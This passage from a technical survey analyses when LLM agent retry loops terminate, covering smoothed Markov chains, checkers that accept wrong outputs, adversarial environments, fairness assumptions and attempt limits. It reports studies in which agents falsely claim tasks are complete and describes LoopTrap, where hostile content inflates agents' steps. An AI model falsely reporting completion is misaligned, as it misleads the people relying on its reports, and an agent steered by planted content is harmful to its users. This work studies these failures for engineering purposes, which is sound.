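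This smoothing formula gives every state a positive chance of both success and failure. The fitted chain therefore ends with probability one whatever the records contain, even if the agent in them never finished anything.

Smoothing can change whether a chain finishes with probability one. Suppose that an agent is "working", "stuck" or "done". The records contain 1,000 steps from "working", of which 500 led to "done", 100 to "stuck" and 400 back to "working". They also contain 1,000 steps from "stuck", all of which led back to "stuck". The raw counts give a chain that finishes with probability 500/600, or 83.3%. Smoothing adds one imaginary step from "stuck" to each of the three states. The two that leave "stuck" give the agent a 2/1,003 chance of escaping at every step, which raises the probability of finishing to one.

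Using the raw counts is also a mistake, because a transition can be possible without appearing in 1,000 steps. An interval avoids both mistakes. The exact 95% interval for the chance of escape runs from 0 to 0.37%. If the true chance is zero, 83.3% of runs finish, and if it is above zero, all of them do. The records are consistent with both cases, so the engineer has to find out why the agent gets stuck.

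Smoothing can also make uncertain estimates look better than they are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that one artificial agent has a 3.4% chance of immediate success from the "retry" state, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. These figures match one real success in about 50 visits plus a second added by smoothing. The exact interval for one success in 50 starts at 0.05%, an eighth of the reported lower limit. With no successes in 100 attempts, a similar calculation that adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure gives a lower limit of 0.025%, almost the same as the exact limit after one real pass.

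ProbGuard limits the problem by smoothing only the transitions that an expert considers possible. For example, it excludes a transition from a crashed car to a car that has reached its destination. The states the chain can reach then depend on the expert's list, which is an improvement because other people can inspect and dispute the list. But smoothing can still distort a safety estimate. If it gives every state a path to an unsafe one, the finite-chain theorem implies that the agent eventually becomes unsafe with probability one, even if no recorded run was unsafe.

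Wang and colleagues dropped smoothing when they applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator, whose controller isn't a language model. The car stayed in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and the probabilities of moving between states were below 10^−5. They calculated that a guarantee with smoothing would take an impractical number of runs. If smoothing adds one imaginary transition to 10,000 recorded steps, it raises the estimated probability of that transition by about 10^−4, which is more than ten times any of those probabilities.

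### Testing whether the agent is memoryless

If the draft-and-repair scaffold is a Markov chain, the fifth repair has the same chance of passing as the first. Wang and colleagues call this memoryless assumption a main threat to their results, because a state built from a few yes-or-no statements may leave out something that affects what happens next.

Differences between tasks can violate the assumption even if the agent keeps no memory between attempts. In the earlier pool of 1,000 tasks, half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. Retrying each task until it passes takes about 5,556 attempts on average for the whole pool, so a chain with a single "attempt" state fitted to those attempts has p = 0.18. This chain underestimates both the share of tasks that pass on the first attempt (18% instead of 50%) and the share still unsolved after 20 attempts (1.9% instead of 6.1%).

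To test whether p is constant, the engineer can count passes separately for each attempt number. In this example, about 500 of 1,000 first attempts pass (50%), then 90 of 500 second attempts (18%) and 45 of 410 third attempts (11%). These rates are clearly incompatible with one constant p. The engineer can fix the model by using separate states for the first attempt, the second attempt, and all later ones.

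Even with this repair, the last state gives every attempt from the third onwards the same chance of success. Almost-sure termination depends on those late attempts, for which the engineer has the fewest records. A chain that fits the first ten attempts well may be wrong about the thousandth, and no finite set of records can rule this out.

Some of the missing memory may be impossible to observe directly. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, use a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state changes over time and affects the chance of success. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, with reasoning and coding in separate continuous conversations. They fitted models to the first 70% of each series and used them to predict the rest. Extra hidden states improved the predictions for two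 of the four combinations of model and task, Claude on reasoning and GPT-5.2 on coding.

This is moderate evidence that successes and failures cluster within a conversation. The clusters could come from the model's memory or from a run of hard questions. Each question was a new task, so the experiment doesn't measure retries after a failure. Even the hidden Markov model assumes that the rules for changing state stay the same throughout the conversation. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that this would be wrong if those rules depended on the number of past failures, which an engineer would suspect in a debugging loop.

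A scaffold can also make the assumption true by design. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn each state of a simulated task into a new prompt that contains no history. In one task, the model crosses a frozen lake on a grid of 16 squares, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability one-third. With a fixed seed, the model always returns the same action in the same state. The software queries the model once per reachable state to build the complete chain, and Storm calculates the exact probability of success. The rules of the simulation supply every probability, so no smoothing or confidence intervals are needed.

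The method works because the ice is random. In a retry loop, a program that fails its tests stays the same until the model changes it, so a memoryless model with a fixed seed would propose the same faulty repair forever. The model's output must therefore vary, and the loop's Markov chain must include the probability of each action. Gross and colleagues could not include those probabilities because Ollama, the software that ran their models, did not provide them.

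## Loops that stop on a wrong answer

Every termination proof above shows that the checker eventually accepts some output. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong outputs, a loop can stop with probability one and still return mostly wrong answers.

### The share of stops that are wrong

Let p now be the chance that an output is right, whether or not it passes. The checker accepts a right output with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt has three possible results:

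```
right and accepted    p·t
wrong and accepted    (1 − p)·f
rejected              otherwise
```

The loop tries again after a rejection, so only the first two results affect what it returns. If attempts are independent, the share of stops that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt).

If the model is right 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and the checker accepts 2% of wrong outputs (f = 0.02) and every right one (t = 1), the loop stops on a wrong answer with probability 0.0198/0.0298, or about 66%. The model produces 99 wrong outputs for every right one, so about two wrong outputs pass the checker for each right one. For the same reason, most positive results from a fairly accurate medical test for a rare disease are false.

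The loop's running time doesn't reveal that it may have stopped on a wrong answer. It stops after 34 attempts on average, compared with 100 for a perfect checker. If the model can't produce a right answer, p is zero and the loop would run forever with a perfect checker. With a checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers (f = 0.02), the loop stops almost surely, after 50 attempts on average, and its answer is always wrong.

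The next table gives the share of wrong stops for checkers that accept every right output:

| p | f = 2% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

For a given p, the share of wrong stops depends only on the ratio f/t. To keep that share below 5% with p = 0.01, the ratio must be at most about 1 in 1,900. If f is zero, false rejections only slow the loop down. Otherwise, they also increase the share of wrong stops, which rises from 66% to 80% in the first example if t falls to 0.5.

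A test suite normally gives the same program the same verdict every time, so f can be the share of the model's wrong outputs that pass, without any random error in the checker. Under full sampling, f is positive if even one wrong output within the length limit passes, because softmax gives that output a positive probability.

More attempts can't remove the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts as

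(pt/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

In the first example, this is 9% for 10 attempts and 32% for 100, and it never exceeds 34%.

### Why late answers are less reliable

If p, f and t are constant on a task, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Across many tasks, answers accepted later are usually less likely to be right, because the tasks still being retried tend to have a low p.

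Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker and much larger test suites as the standard of correctness. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they analysed, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong.

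Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For several models, this share was so large that even unlimited retries couldn't match the accuracy of GPT-4o on a single attempt. Iyengar reports that f rises with a model's ability. Both findings can hold because a stronger model can make subtler mistakes and still make far fewer of them. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, 19% of stops are wrong, compared with 3% when p = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

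Stroebl and colleagues explain the decline over attempts with two kinds of task. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The checker has t = 1 and f = 0.25. These values give:

| Attempt | Tasks still unfinished before it | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 58% |
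| 4 | 12% | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt makes things worse on average, so the loop should stop after two. If the harm is more than about five times the good, it's better not to run the loop at all.

They also tested this with real outputs, replaying 200 programs per task in 1,000 random orders. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though attempts carried no penalty. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and they found no clear reason for the difference. The arithmetic implies a ceiling, but the best limit depends on the model, the tests and the penalty for a mistake.

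*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more false ones among problems that had needed more attempts. The paper estimates the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − p)f divided by the pass rate, which is the formula above with its denominator measured from data. For a problem that first passes on attempt N, it takes the pass rate to be 1/N. With f = 0.02 and p close to zero, an answer that first passes on attempt 40 has about an 80% chance of being wrong. This estimate is rough. It exceeds 100% after attempt 50 because 1/N falls below (1 − p)f, and the true pass rate can't be that low.

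### Adding more judges

An engineer might try to reduce f by having several language models judge each answer and taking a majority vote. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes, but Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight judges.

Using k judges instead of one increases the share of wrong stops if it multiplies f by more than it multiplies t. Suppose that a third of wrong answers are persuasive, and that each judge accepts right answers with probability 0.9, persuasive wrong answers with probability 0.8, and other wrong answers never. With p = 0.5, 22.9% of stops are wrong with one judge, compared with 25% with a very large panel, which accepts every right answer and every persuasive wrong one. Iyengar finds that real judges meet the condition for harm on MATH-500 but not on the science questions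 of GPQA.

If the checker gives scores, the engineer can also raise the acceptance threshold, which lowers both f and t. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses this trade-off and shows that a sampling method's loss also depends on how well the model covers the good answers.

### Wrong answers when tasks share a budget

A checker's errors also matter for Reset-and-Discard (ReD), which tries every task once before retrying any. Meir and colleagues prove that ReD still solves the most tasks on average if the rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to less than one. In the notation above, this means (1 − t) + f < 1, or f < t.

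The chance that an attempt passes is f + (t − f)p, which increases with p only if t is greater than f. When it is, each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, which makes ReD's order the best one. This condition is very easy to meet and doesn't make the results reliable. The first example above meets it, with f = 0.02 and t = 1, but two-thirds of its answers are wrong.

Meir and colleagues simulated checker errors on recorded answers from Llama 3.1 8B. With f = 0.25 and t = 0.95, the share of GSM8K problems for which the checker accepted a right answer levelled off at 90.3%, compared with 99.0% for a perfect checker. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, it levelled off at 63.1%. These limits were the same for ReD and for finishing one task at a time, because changing the order of attempts can't correct a false acceptance.

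With a budget averaging one attempt per GSM8K problem, the errors helped the method that finishes one task at a time. Its share of correctly solved problems rose from 33.6% to 67.5%, because false acceptances let it move on from hard problems that would otherwise have used up the budget.

### When the model declares the task done

In many agents, the model itself ends the loop, so f is the chance that it signals completion while work remains. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13 of them, stopping normally depends on a signal that the model generates. In three, the framework's own code decides, and the documentation of the remaining one, CrewAI, was unclear. The signals take several forms:

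| Signal from the model | Examples |
|---|---|
| An agreed phrase in its text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A reply that calls no tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, Vercel AI SDK |
| A call to a special "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |

The survey covers frameworks chosen for their variety, so it doesn't show how common each signal is among all agents. A reply without a tool call is a particularly ambiguous signal, since it might be a question. OpenHands, a coding agent whose source code Wang and colleagues read separately, records a run that ends this way as "finished", although it has another status for stuck agents.

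One study measured how well models track their progress in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. Each model had to end every message with a tag for the current stage of the task, and the study compared this tag with the true state of the simulation. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in between.

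Most of these errors wouldn't stop a loop early. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage and 10–18% claimed completion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 still falsely claimed completion in roughly one of every ten mid-task messages. If these errors were independent, about 65% of runs with ten such messages would stop too soon. The true share is probably lower, because errors cluster in particular runs.

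Some newer models make the opposite error and often fail to recognise that a task is complete. GPT-6 Astra gave the right stage in every mid-task message, once the researchers had removed extra formatting that their parser couldn't read, but it recognised a completed task only 48% of the time. In a loop that relied on these tags, f would be close to zero but t would be about a half, so the loop would often continue after the work was done.

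In a version of the benchmark without a simulated customer, the model ends each task by calling a function named "done". GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. In one run, an agent declared a slow internet connection fixed when its speed was 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200. A zero score doesn't always mean that the model stopped too early, but these results show that a call to "done" doesn't guarantee the task was completed correctly.

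The rate of false claims also depends on the situation. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Some of these claims may reflect a reasonable belief that the model's own part was over. A scaffold that stops on such a claim would still leave the task unfinished, and an f measured under normal conditions would be far too low here.

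False claims were much rarer in a separate test with complete runs. When the scaffold relied on a completion tag, 1.6% of runs stopped too early, while 22.7% ended because the model left out a tag. The risk of relying on the model's claims therefore varies greatly with the task and the form of the signal.

### Requiring evidence before stopping

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes *evidence-carrying termination*. The model may still propose to stop, but it must submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to recorded tool results. An ordinary program then checks that:

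- the certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool calls;
- it contains every required part of the answer and no forbidden extras;
- each cited tool call exists, succeeded, and concerns the right subject and dates;
- repeating the stated calculation on the cited data gives the claimed value.

If any check fails, the loop continues and the program reports the reason. For example, if the model's answer gives a total for March, the program checks that it cites successful queries for March and adds up the figures again.

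Liu built 48 artificial tasks, such as looking up records, adding up values and comparing dates, and used 36 of them for the final test. Each task had one clean version and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing part or a citation of a tool call that never happened. The program let the agent stop in none of the 288 faulty cases, while an existing rule-based critic let it stop in 252. A language model that read the full record let it stop in 56 and also rejected half of the clean cases.

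This comparison favours the new method because, as the paper acknowledges, Liu designed the faults to match the method's checks. The 288 cases are also closer to eight separate results, because the older critic failed on seven of the eight faults for every task.

A second experiment let agents continue working after a rejection. On 22 new tasks, each run three times from an unfinished state, the evidence check allowed no unsupported stops in 66 runs. The older critic, with its usual surrounding software, allowed 40. This is stronger evidence because the agents produced their own proposals. However, even if all 66 runs were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.4%.

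The evidence check turned only some wrong stops into successes. The published totals imply that 31 of the 66 runs reached a supported answer, compared with 26 for the older system. The other 35 ended without one, within a budget of four decisions. The check added about 4,650 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run, which is worth it if a false report of completion would be harmful.

### Checkers that rarely accept wrong outputs

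Some problems have exact tests. To check a proposed factorisation, a program can multiply the factors and compare the product with the original number. To check a function with few possible inputs, it can test every input. In both cases, f is zero if the checking program is correct.

A *proof kernel*, the part of a program such as Coq that does the checking, offers the same for mathematical proofs. A false proof could still get through if the kernel has an error or the scaffold lets the model add its own axioms. Without such faults, f is zero for the stated theorem, and more attempts don't raise the chance of accepting a false proof.

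Ordinary tests are weaker because they check only a sample of inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests and a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000. Adding random tests therefore catches common errors quickly but does little to catch rare ones.

Even an exact checker only compares the output with its specification. Liu notes that a list of requirements can omit something important and that the record of tool calls can be false. In both cases, a valid certificate can support a wrong answer.

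One of the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues collected was supposed to sort a list of number words, but it dropped duplicates, so "two one two" became "one two". Suppose a specification requires only that the output be in order and contain the same distinct words as the input. The program meets this specification, and a proof kernel would correctly accept a proof that it does. If 1% of the model's attempts produce a program with a valid proof that keeps duplicates, and 2% produce one that drops them, the loop returns a faulty program two-thirds of the time.

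## Loops in which the environment is adversarial and the model is random

An agent that uses tools reads search results, files and messages from users, and what it reads affects its chance of success. An engineer who controls the sampler can treat the model's output as random, but usually has no probability distribution for what a website will return or what a user will ask next. A termination proof can model the output as probabilistic choice and everything from the environment as demonic choice. Whether the loop stops depends on how far the environment can lower the chance of success, and on whether it acts before or after the model.

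### Agents as Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which some states have a decision instead of a random step. *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems (Technical Report)* (Lengál, Lin and colleagues, 2017) uses such processes to model networks of computers, with a demonic scheduler making the decisions. For an agent, the environment chooses a tool result, a user's message or which process runs next, and the model then draws an output at random.

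A *strategy* is a rule that gives the environment's decision for every possible history. It can use the model's past outputs but not its future ones. Once we fix a strategy σ, only random choices remain, so the loop has a probability of stopping, P_σ(T < ∞). The loop terminates almost surely if this probability is one for every strategy. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1983) characterises the programs that terminate almost surely in this sense.

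### One loop in three environments

Suppose a tool returns a list of k records, the model picks one uniformly at random, and the checker accepts only the right record. If the list contains that record, the attempt passes with probability 1/k. The environment chooses a new list before each attempt.

If every list contains the right record and has at most 20 entries, each attempt passes with probability at least 1/20. By the uniform-floor argument, the loop then takes at most 20 attempts on average, whatever strategy the environment uses. The average is exactly 20 if the environment always returns 20 records. In general, if each attempt has a chance of at least ε of passing on every input the environment can choose, the expected number of attempts is at most 1/ε.

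If the environment can also return lists without the right record, it can do so every time, and the loop then runs forever with probability one, however favourable the other lists are. Similarly, if an agent stops only when a user approves its work, a user who always asks for another change can keep it running forever.

In a larger scaffold, the environment may need a combination of decisions to block the loop. If there are finitely many states, a program can search for one:

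1. Start with the set of all states in which the loop is still running.
2. Remove every random state that has a possible transition out of the set.
3. Remove every decision state from which all choices lead out of the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From any remaining state, the environment can keep the loop running forever, because it always has a choice for which every random outcome is also a remaining state. If the loop can't reach any of these states, it stops almost surely, and a single upper bound on its expected running time holds for every environment strategy.

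Finally, suppose that every list contains the right record but can have any length. Each attempt then has a positive chance of success, but these chances have no positive lower bound. If the environment returns (n + 1)² records on attempt n, half of the runs never stop, by the product condition for falling probabilities. If it instead returns 200 records on the first attempt and doubles the number on each later attempt, the chances of success add up to 1%, so at least 99% of runs never stop. The environment can make the probability of stopping arbitrarily small but not zero, because the first attempt always has some chance of success.

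The environment can do this only by lengthening the list during the run. If it must keep the same k throughout, the loop stops almost surely in finite expected time, but no single bound covers every k, as with the fixed unknown rates of the draft-and-repair scaffold. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* uses the term *bounded almost-sure termination* for the stronger property, in which one bound holds for every strategy. Among the loops above, only the one with at most 20 records has this property.

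A real model has a limited context window. If the window holds at most 10,000 records and the scaffold rejects longer lists, the model has at least a 1/10,000 chance of choosing the right record from each list it reads. If the scaffold instead shortens long lists to fit, it may remove the right record, and the environment can then keep the loop from ever terminating.

### Who moves first

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* uses a fair coin to show why it matters when an adversary chooses. If the adversary guesses the result before the flip, it is right with probability ½. If it guesses after seeing the coin, it can be right every time, or never.

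A lower bound on the chance of success must account for everything the environment can do until the checker returns its result, including changing the checker. If the environment must choose the tests before the model writes a program, it can at worst choose the tests that the program is least likely to pass. If it can change the tests after reading the program, it may be able to reject every program, even though the model's output distribution is the same in both cases.

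An adversary who moves first sometimes has little power. The von Neumann trick produces a fair result from a biased coin by flipping it twice, taking the first flip if the two differ, and starting again otherwise. *A Demonic Outcome Logic* considers an adversary who sets the probability of heads, b, between ε and 1 − ε before each pair of flips. A pair ends the loop with probability 2b(1 − b), which is at least 2ε(1 − ε). Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely for every b, so the result is fair whatever the adversary does. With ε = 0.1, the loop takes at most about 5.6 pairs on average.

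### Keeping the two choices apart in a proof

Demonic Outcome Logic uses separate symbols for random and adversarial choices. A ⊕_p B means A holds with probability p and B otherwise. A & B means A or B holds, with probabilities the adversary controls.

Take the loop with at most 20 records. For each k that the environment may choose, one attempt leads to

stopped ⊕_{1/k} running.

Since 1/k is at least 1/20, each of these 20 statements implies

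stopped ⊕_{1/20} (stopped & running).

The loop stops with probability 1/20, and the proof assumes nothing about whether it stops or continues in the remaining 19/20 of cases. The environment's decision joins the 20 statements with &, and since they are now identical, we can merge them into one. The logic's loop rule then gives almost-sure termination, because every attempt makes progress with a fixed positive probability.

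If the environment can overrule the checker after the model's output, the proof must consider each output separately. Each case gives "stopped & running", which contains no probability, so the loop rule doesn't apply. To enforce this order, the logic lets its rule for demonic choice start only from a statement that holds in every state, not from a random mixture such as "heads with probability ½, otherwise tails". Without this restriction, one could prove that an adversary who has seen the coin guesses correctly only half the time.

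The logic also excludes demonic choices from infinite sets, so it can't express a tool that always returns a list but may choose any length. If the program instead builds the list one record at a time, with the environment choosing after each record whether to add another, the environment could keep adding records forever and the first attempt would never end.

Reasoning about several processes at once is harder still. *Towards Concurrent Quantitative Separation Logic* (2022) reports that there are few techniques for proving almost-sure termination in this setting. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024) has since added rules for loops with no fixed limit on iterations.

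### Assuming fairness instead

An older way to prove that a program eventually does something good is to exclude runs that are considered *unfair*. *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, by Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, developed proofs for programs that terminate only in fair runs. Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) give the simple example of a loop that can either do nothing or end on each pass. Demonic choice allows it to do nothing forever. *Strong fairness* requires that an option available infinitely often is taken infinitely often, so every fair run ends. An ordinary ranking function can't prove this, because doing nothing leaves the state unchanged and so can't reduce any measure of remaining work.

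With a uniform lower bound on outcome probabilities, we don't need to assume that the model is fair. Suppose an outcome has probability at least ε > 0 whenever it is possible, and it is possible infinitely often. These probabilities sum to infinity, so by Lévy's version of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the outcome happens infinitely often with probability one, whatever strategy the environment uses.

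The floor doesn't make the environment fair. A tool that could return the right record may still leave it out every time. If we assumed that the tool is fair, we could prove that the loop stops, but only because the assumption rules out the behaviour that blocks it. van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, give the example of Bob, who keeps phoning Alice. Fairness implies that she will eventually answer, but she may not want to talk to him. They regard fairness assumptions as unwarranted by default, though justified in some cases, such as a protocol that keeps resending messages over an unreliable channel.

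Without a floor on the model's chance of success, assuming fairness can lead to a wrong conclusion even about the model. When the tool returns (n + 1)² records on attempt n, the model can pick the right one on every attempt, so fairness implies that it eventually does. But the loop runs forever with probability ½, and the fairness assumption excludes those runs.

Whether this mistake occurs depends on how the engineer defines the options. If "pick the right record" is one option throughout the run, it is available infinitely often. If the state includes the attempt number, no state repeats and each attempt has its own transition to success. Each of these transitions is available only once, so fairness does not require the loop to take it, and the endless runs count as fair.

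Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this second, more cautious version strong fairness of transitions. They prove that, if each state has at most countably many transitions, strong fairness guarantees reaching a goal if and only if the goal is reached with probability one under every assignment of positive probabilities to the transitions. Both guarantees fail if a run can avoid the goal forever without repeating a state.

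In a system with finitely many states, every endless run repeats some state, so fairness assumptions can replace probabilities. Zuck, Pnueli and Kesten use this in *Automatic Verification of Free Choice* to check simple claims that something happens with probability one. They replace the random choices with demonic ones that must be strongly fair, so the check involves no probabilities.

### Why fairness gives no time bound

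Fairness only restricts what happens over an endless run, so any finite delay is fair. The loop of Apt and colleagues, for example, can do nothing a billion times and then end. A uniform floor bounds both the average delay and its quantiles, but fairness can't provide either because it gives no probabilities for the delays.

Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* proposes a stronger assumption. For every run, there must be some number k such that no available option is passed over more than k times in a row. Since k is unknown, this gives no time limit in advance, but whether a loop stops at all can depend on it.

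Suppose two processes, a writer and a tester, share a draft. Each time the writer runs, it replaces the draft with a new one, which is right with probability ½. The tester ends the loop if the current draft is right. A scheduler that can read the drafts runs the writer until it produces a wrong one, and only then runs the tester. Both processes run infinitely often with probability one, so the scheduler is fair in the ordinary sense, but the loop never stops.

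Finitary fairness requires the scheduler to run the tester after at most k turns of the writer. If the writer produces k correct drafts in a row, which has probability 2^−k, the tester must check a correct one. So the loop stops almost surely, after at most 2^k rounds of writing and testing on average (1,024 for k = 10). Lengál and colleagues automated proofs under finitary fairness and verified several systems that don't terminate almost surely under ordinary fairness, including Herman's protocol, which lets a network recover from a faulty state.

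### Extreme fairness

Strong fairness for a single outcome also allows patterns that a random model would almost never produce. Suppose a checker works only on even-numbered attempts. If the model is right on every odd attempt and wrong on every even one, it gives infinitely many right answers, but the loop never stops.

Amir Pnueli's *extreme fairness* rules this out. It requires that if a program makes a random choice infinitely often while a given condition on the state holds, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often under that condition. This applies to any condition that a logical formula can express, such as "the attempt number is even". Van Glabbeek and Höfner explain why the conditions must be restricted in this way. If any set of transitions could serve as a fairness requirement, one could construct a requirement to exclude each endless run, and no endless run would be fair.

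This restriction connects fairness with probability. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least ε, the runs that violate a given requirement have total probability zero. Because there are only countably many formulas, the runs that violate at least one requirement also have total probability zero. A loop that stops on every extremely fair run therefore stops with probability one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a similar result, that most infinite runs satisfy a related notion called parametric fairness.

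For programs with finitely many states, the converse is also true. With infinitely many states it can fail, because extreme fairness depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose the repair loop has no upper limit on failing tests. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, a third of runs that start from one failing test never stop, and almost all of these are extremely fair. The loop with p = q = ½ has the same possible outcomes, so the same endless runs are extremely fair there too. Extreme fairness therefore can't be used to prove that the balanced loop stops, although the loop stops with probability one.

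### When to treat the environment as random

Treating a random choice as demonic can make a true claim about termination impossible to prove, but it can't make a false one provable. Treating a demonic choice as random can make a false claim provable, but it is justified if the chance of a helpful outcome is at least some fixed positive number after every possible history, including histories that the environment has influenced.

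If a model's logits are bounded and it samples from its full distribution, any fixed acceptable output has a minimum positive probability on every attempt, whatever the input, so the loop terminates almost surely. That minimum can be tiny, so hostile input could still make the wait far too long. This guarantee fails if the environment can change which outputs pass or shut down a tool that the agent needs.

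Network faults are a less clear case. They don't normally depend on what the agent writes, so it is plausible to model them as random. But an overall failure rate, like a benchmark score, doesn't show whether retries help, since the server may always reject the same requests. An engineer needs evidence that calls still succeed after many consecutive failures.

Demonic choice is usually the better assumption for websites, users and other agents, because they can react to the agent and some may be hostile. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reported that hostile content made eight test agents with simulated tools take 3.57 times as many steps on average before stopping. A success rate measured on ordinary inputs is therefore not a lower bound on the success rate of an agent that reads material from strangers.

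An engineer can sometimes make the environment's choice random. In the loop with a writer and a tester, the scaffold could flip a fair coin at each step to decide which process runs. Starting from a wrong draft, the loop would then stop almost surely, after eight steps on average. The coin must be independent of the drafts, and no other component may read the drafts and then delay the tester.

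## Attempt limits in deployed agent frameworks

Deployed agents often have a limit on how long they can run. Agent frameworks offer settings for this, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain and `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK. A loop with a limit stops regardless of the model's success probability, but that probability still determines how often it stops without a passing output.

### What a limit changes

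A scaffold that makes at most N attempts is certain to terminate if every model call and every check halts, even if an opponent chooses the model's outputs. A timeout on each attempt can enforce this condition. For example, 20 attempts of at most one minute each take at most 20 minutes.

The uncertainty moves from stopping to success. If attempts are independent with a constant p, the loop fails with probability (1 − p)^N and makes

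(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

attempts on average. With p = 0.1 and a limit of 20, it fails 12% of the time and makes 8.8 attempts on average. A 99% success rate requires a limit of 44, which raises the average only to 9.9 because few runs need the extra attempts. On a task with p = 0, however, every run uses all 44.

A framework may count model calls or workflow steps instead of attempts. If an agent needs four model calls to edit a program and run its tests, a limit of 20 calls allows five attempts. With p = 0.1, the loop then fails 59% of the time.

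The scaffold also needs a clear way to report failure. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, which the surrounding program can handle. A scaffold that returned its last output instead would pass on something the checker had rejected.

### Choosing the limit

An engineer with a required success rate can calculate the attempt limit N from p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, but should use the lower confidence bound on p from test runs, not the observed pass rate. A limit of 44 gives a 99% success rate if p is 0.1, but if p is actually 0.05, the loop fails about 10% of the time.

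The other approach is to compare the value of a success, v, with the cost of an attempt, c. One more attempt gains p·v − c on average, where p is its chance of success. If p is known and constant, this gain is the same after 200 failures as at the start, so the best policy is either to continue until an attempt succeeds or not to start. A finite limit makes sense on these grounds only if p falls, or if each failure is evidence that p was low from the start.

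If the conditional success probability p_n never rises, the engineer should continue while p_n·v is at least c. Take the earlier pool of tasks whose success probabilities have a Beta distribution with α = ½ and β = 1. For a randomly chosen task, p_n = 0.5/(n + 0.5). If a success is worth as much as 100 attempts cost, the last worthwhile attempt is the 49th:

| Limit | Tasks solved | Mean attempts per task | Net gain per task, in attempts |
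|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 3.1 | 60 |
| 20 | 81% | 7.0 | 74 |
| 49 | 87% | 11.4 | 76 |
| 200 | 94% | 24.1 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 55.1 | 42 |
| None | 100% | infinite | infinite loss |

The exact limit matters little here, since halving or doubling the limit of 49 reduces the net gain by only about 2%. Having no limit is far worse, even though the loop would eventually solve every task. A lower limit is better if the checker can accept wrong outputs, because outputs that pass on later attempts are less reliable.

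### A formal proof for bounded loops

Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defines a small formal language for agents and proves that its bounded loops halt. The loop has two rules, where e is the loop body, v is the current state and n is the number of passes left:

```
fix_0 e v  →  v
fix_n e v  →  e (fix_{n−1} e) v      for n > 0
```

On each pass, the body receives a copy of the loop with one fewer pass left and can call that copy to continue. When no passes remain, the loop returns its state unchanged. The loop therefore makes at most n passes if every model and tool call halts and the body calls its copy at most once per pass. Liu checked the main proofs in Coq, treating model and tool calls as functions that always return, but acknowledges that timeouts and rate limits may violate this assumption.

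The proofs cover only models at temperature zero, although the paper's example of a production agent uses 0.7. Halting doesn't depend on temperature, because the limit on passes stops the loop whatever the model outputs. The restriction does affect success, since a deterministic model given the same prompt each time repeats its first failure until the limit.

The condition of one call per pass is more important, because the typing rule also accepts a body that calls the loop twice, like an agent that hands work to two copies of itself. Such a loop still halts, but it can make 2^n − 1 passes, which is more than a million for n = 20.

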